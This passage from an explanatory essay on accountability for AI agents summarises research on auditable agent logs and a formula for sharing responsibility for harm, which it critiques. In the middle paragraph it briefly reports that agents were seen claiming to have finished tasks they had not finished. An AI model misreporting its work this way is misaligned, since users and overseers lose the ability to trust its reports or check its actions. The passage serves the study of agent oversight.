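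Identifying the account is only the beginning. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what an investigator needs to be able to establish afterwards:

- What the agent did, in enough detail to reconstruct it.
- The circumstances, including failed attempts, retries and approvals.
- Whether each action followed the rules that applied to it.
- The chain from the user through the agent to the tools and services it used.
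- Whether anyone has altered the record.

If the accountant's firm requires her approval before any filing, but the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule. The agent's own report is no substitute, since Shapira and colleagues saw agents report finishing tasks that they hadn't finished. Better records need not slow an agent much. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and storing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

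*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes calculating shares of responsibility from such records. It measures a party's contribution by how much less likely the harm would have been without that party's decisions. Each party's share is proportional to its contribution if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero if it couldn't. Institutions such as regulators and standards bodies take the remainder, so that the shares add up to 1.

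The calculation has an important gap because it doesn't determine how much responsibility is left for institutions. If the accountant and the developer could each have prevented the fine, each has a contribution of 1, and their shares must be equal. But the formula allows shares of 1/2 each, with nothing left for institutions, as well as 3/10 each, with 4/10 left over. Treating foreseeability as yes or no is also crude, because an obvious harm counts the same as one that was only just foreseeable.

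Hu and colleagues would give the end user a negligible share of responsibility unless she had authorised the action beforehand or someone had told her of the risk. The accountant, who knew the risk and chose to hand over the filing, couldn't claim that exemption, and neither could MJ Rathbun's operator. A user would have a much better claim to it if her product began to act without her approval because the company had changed a default setting.
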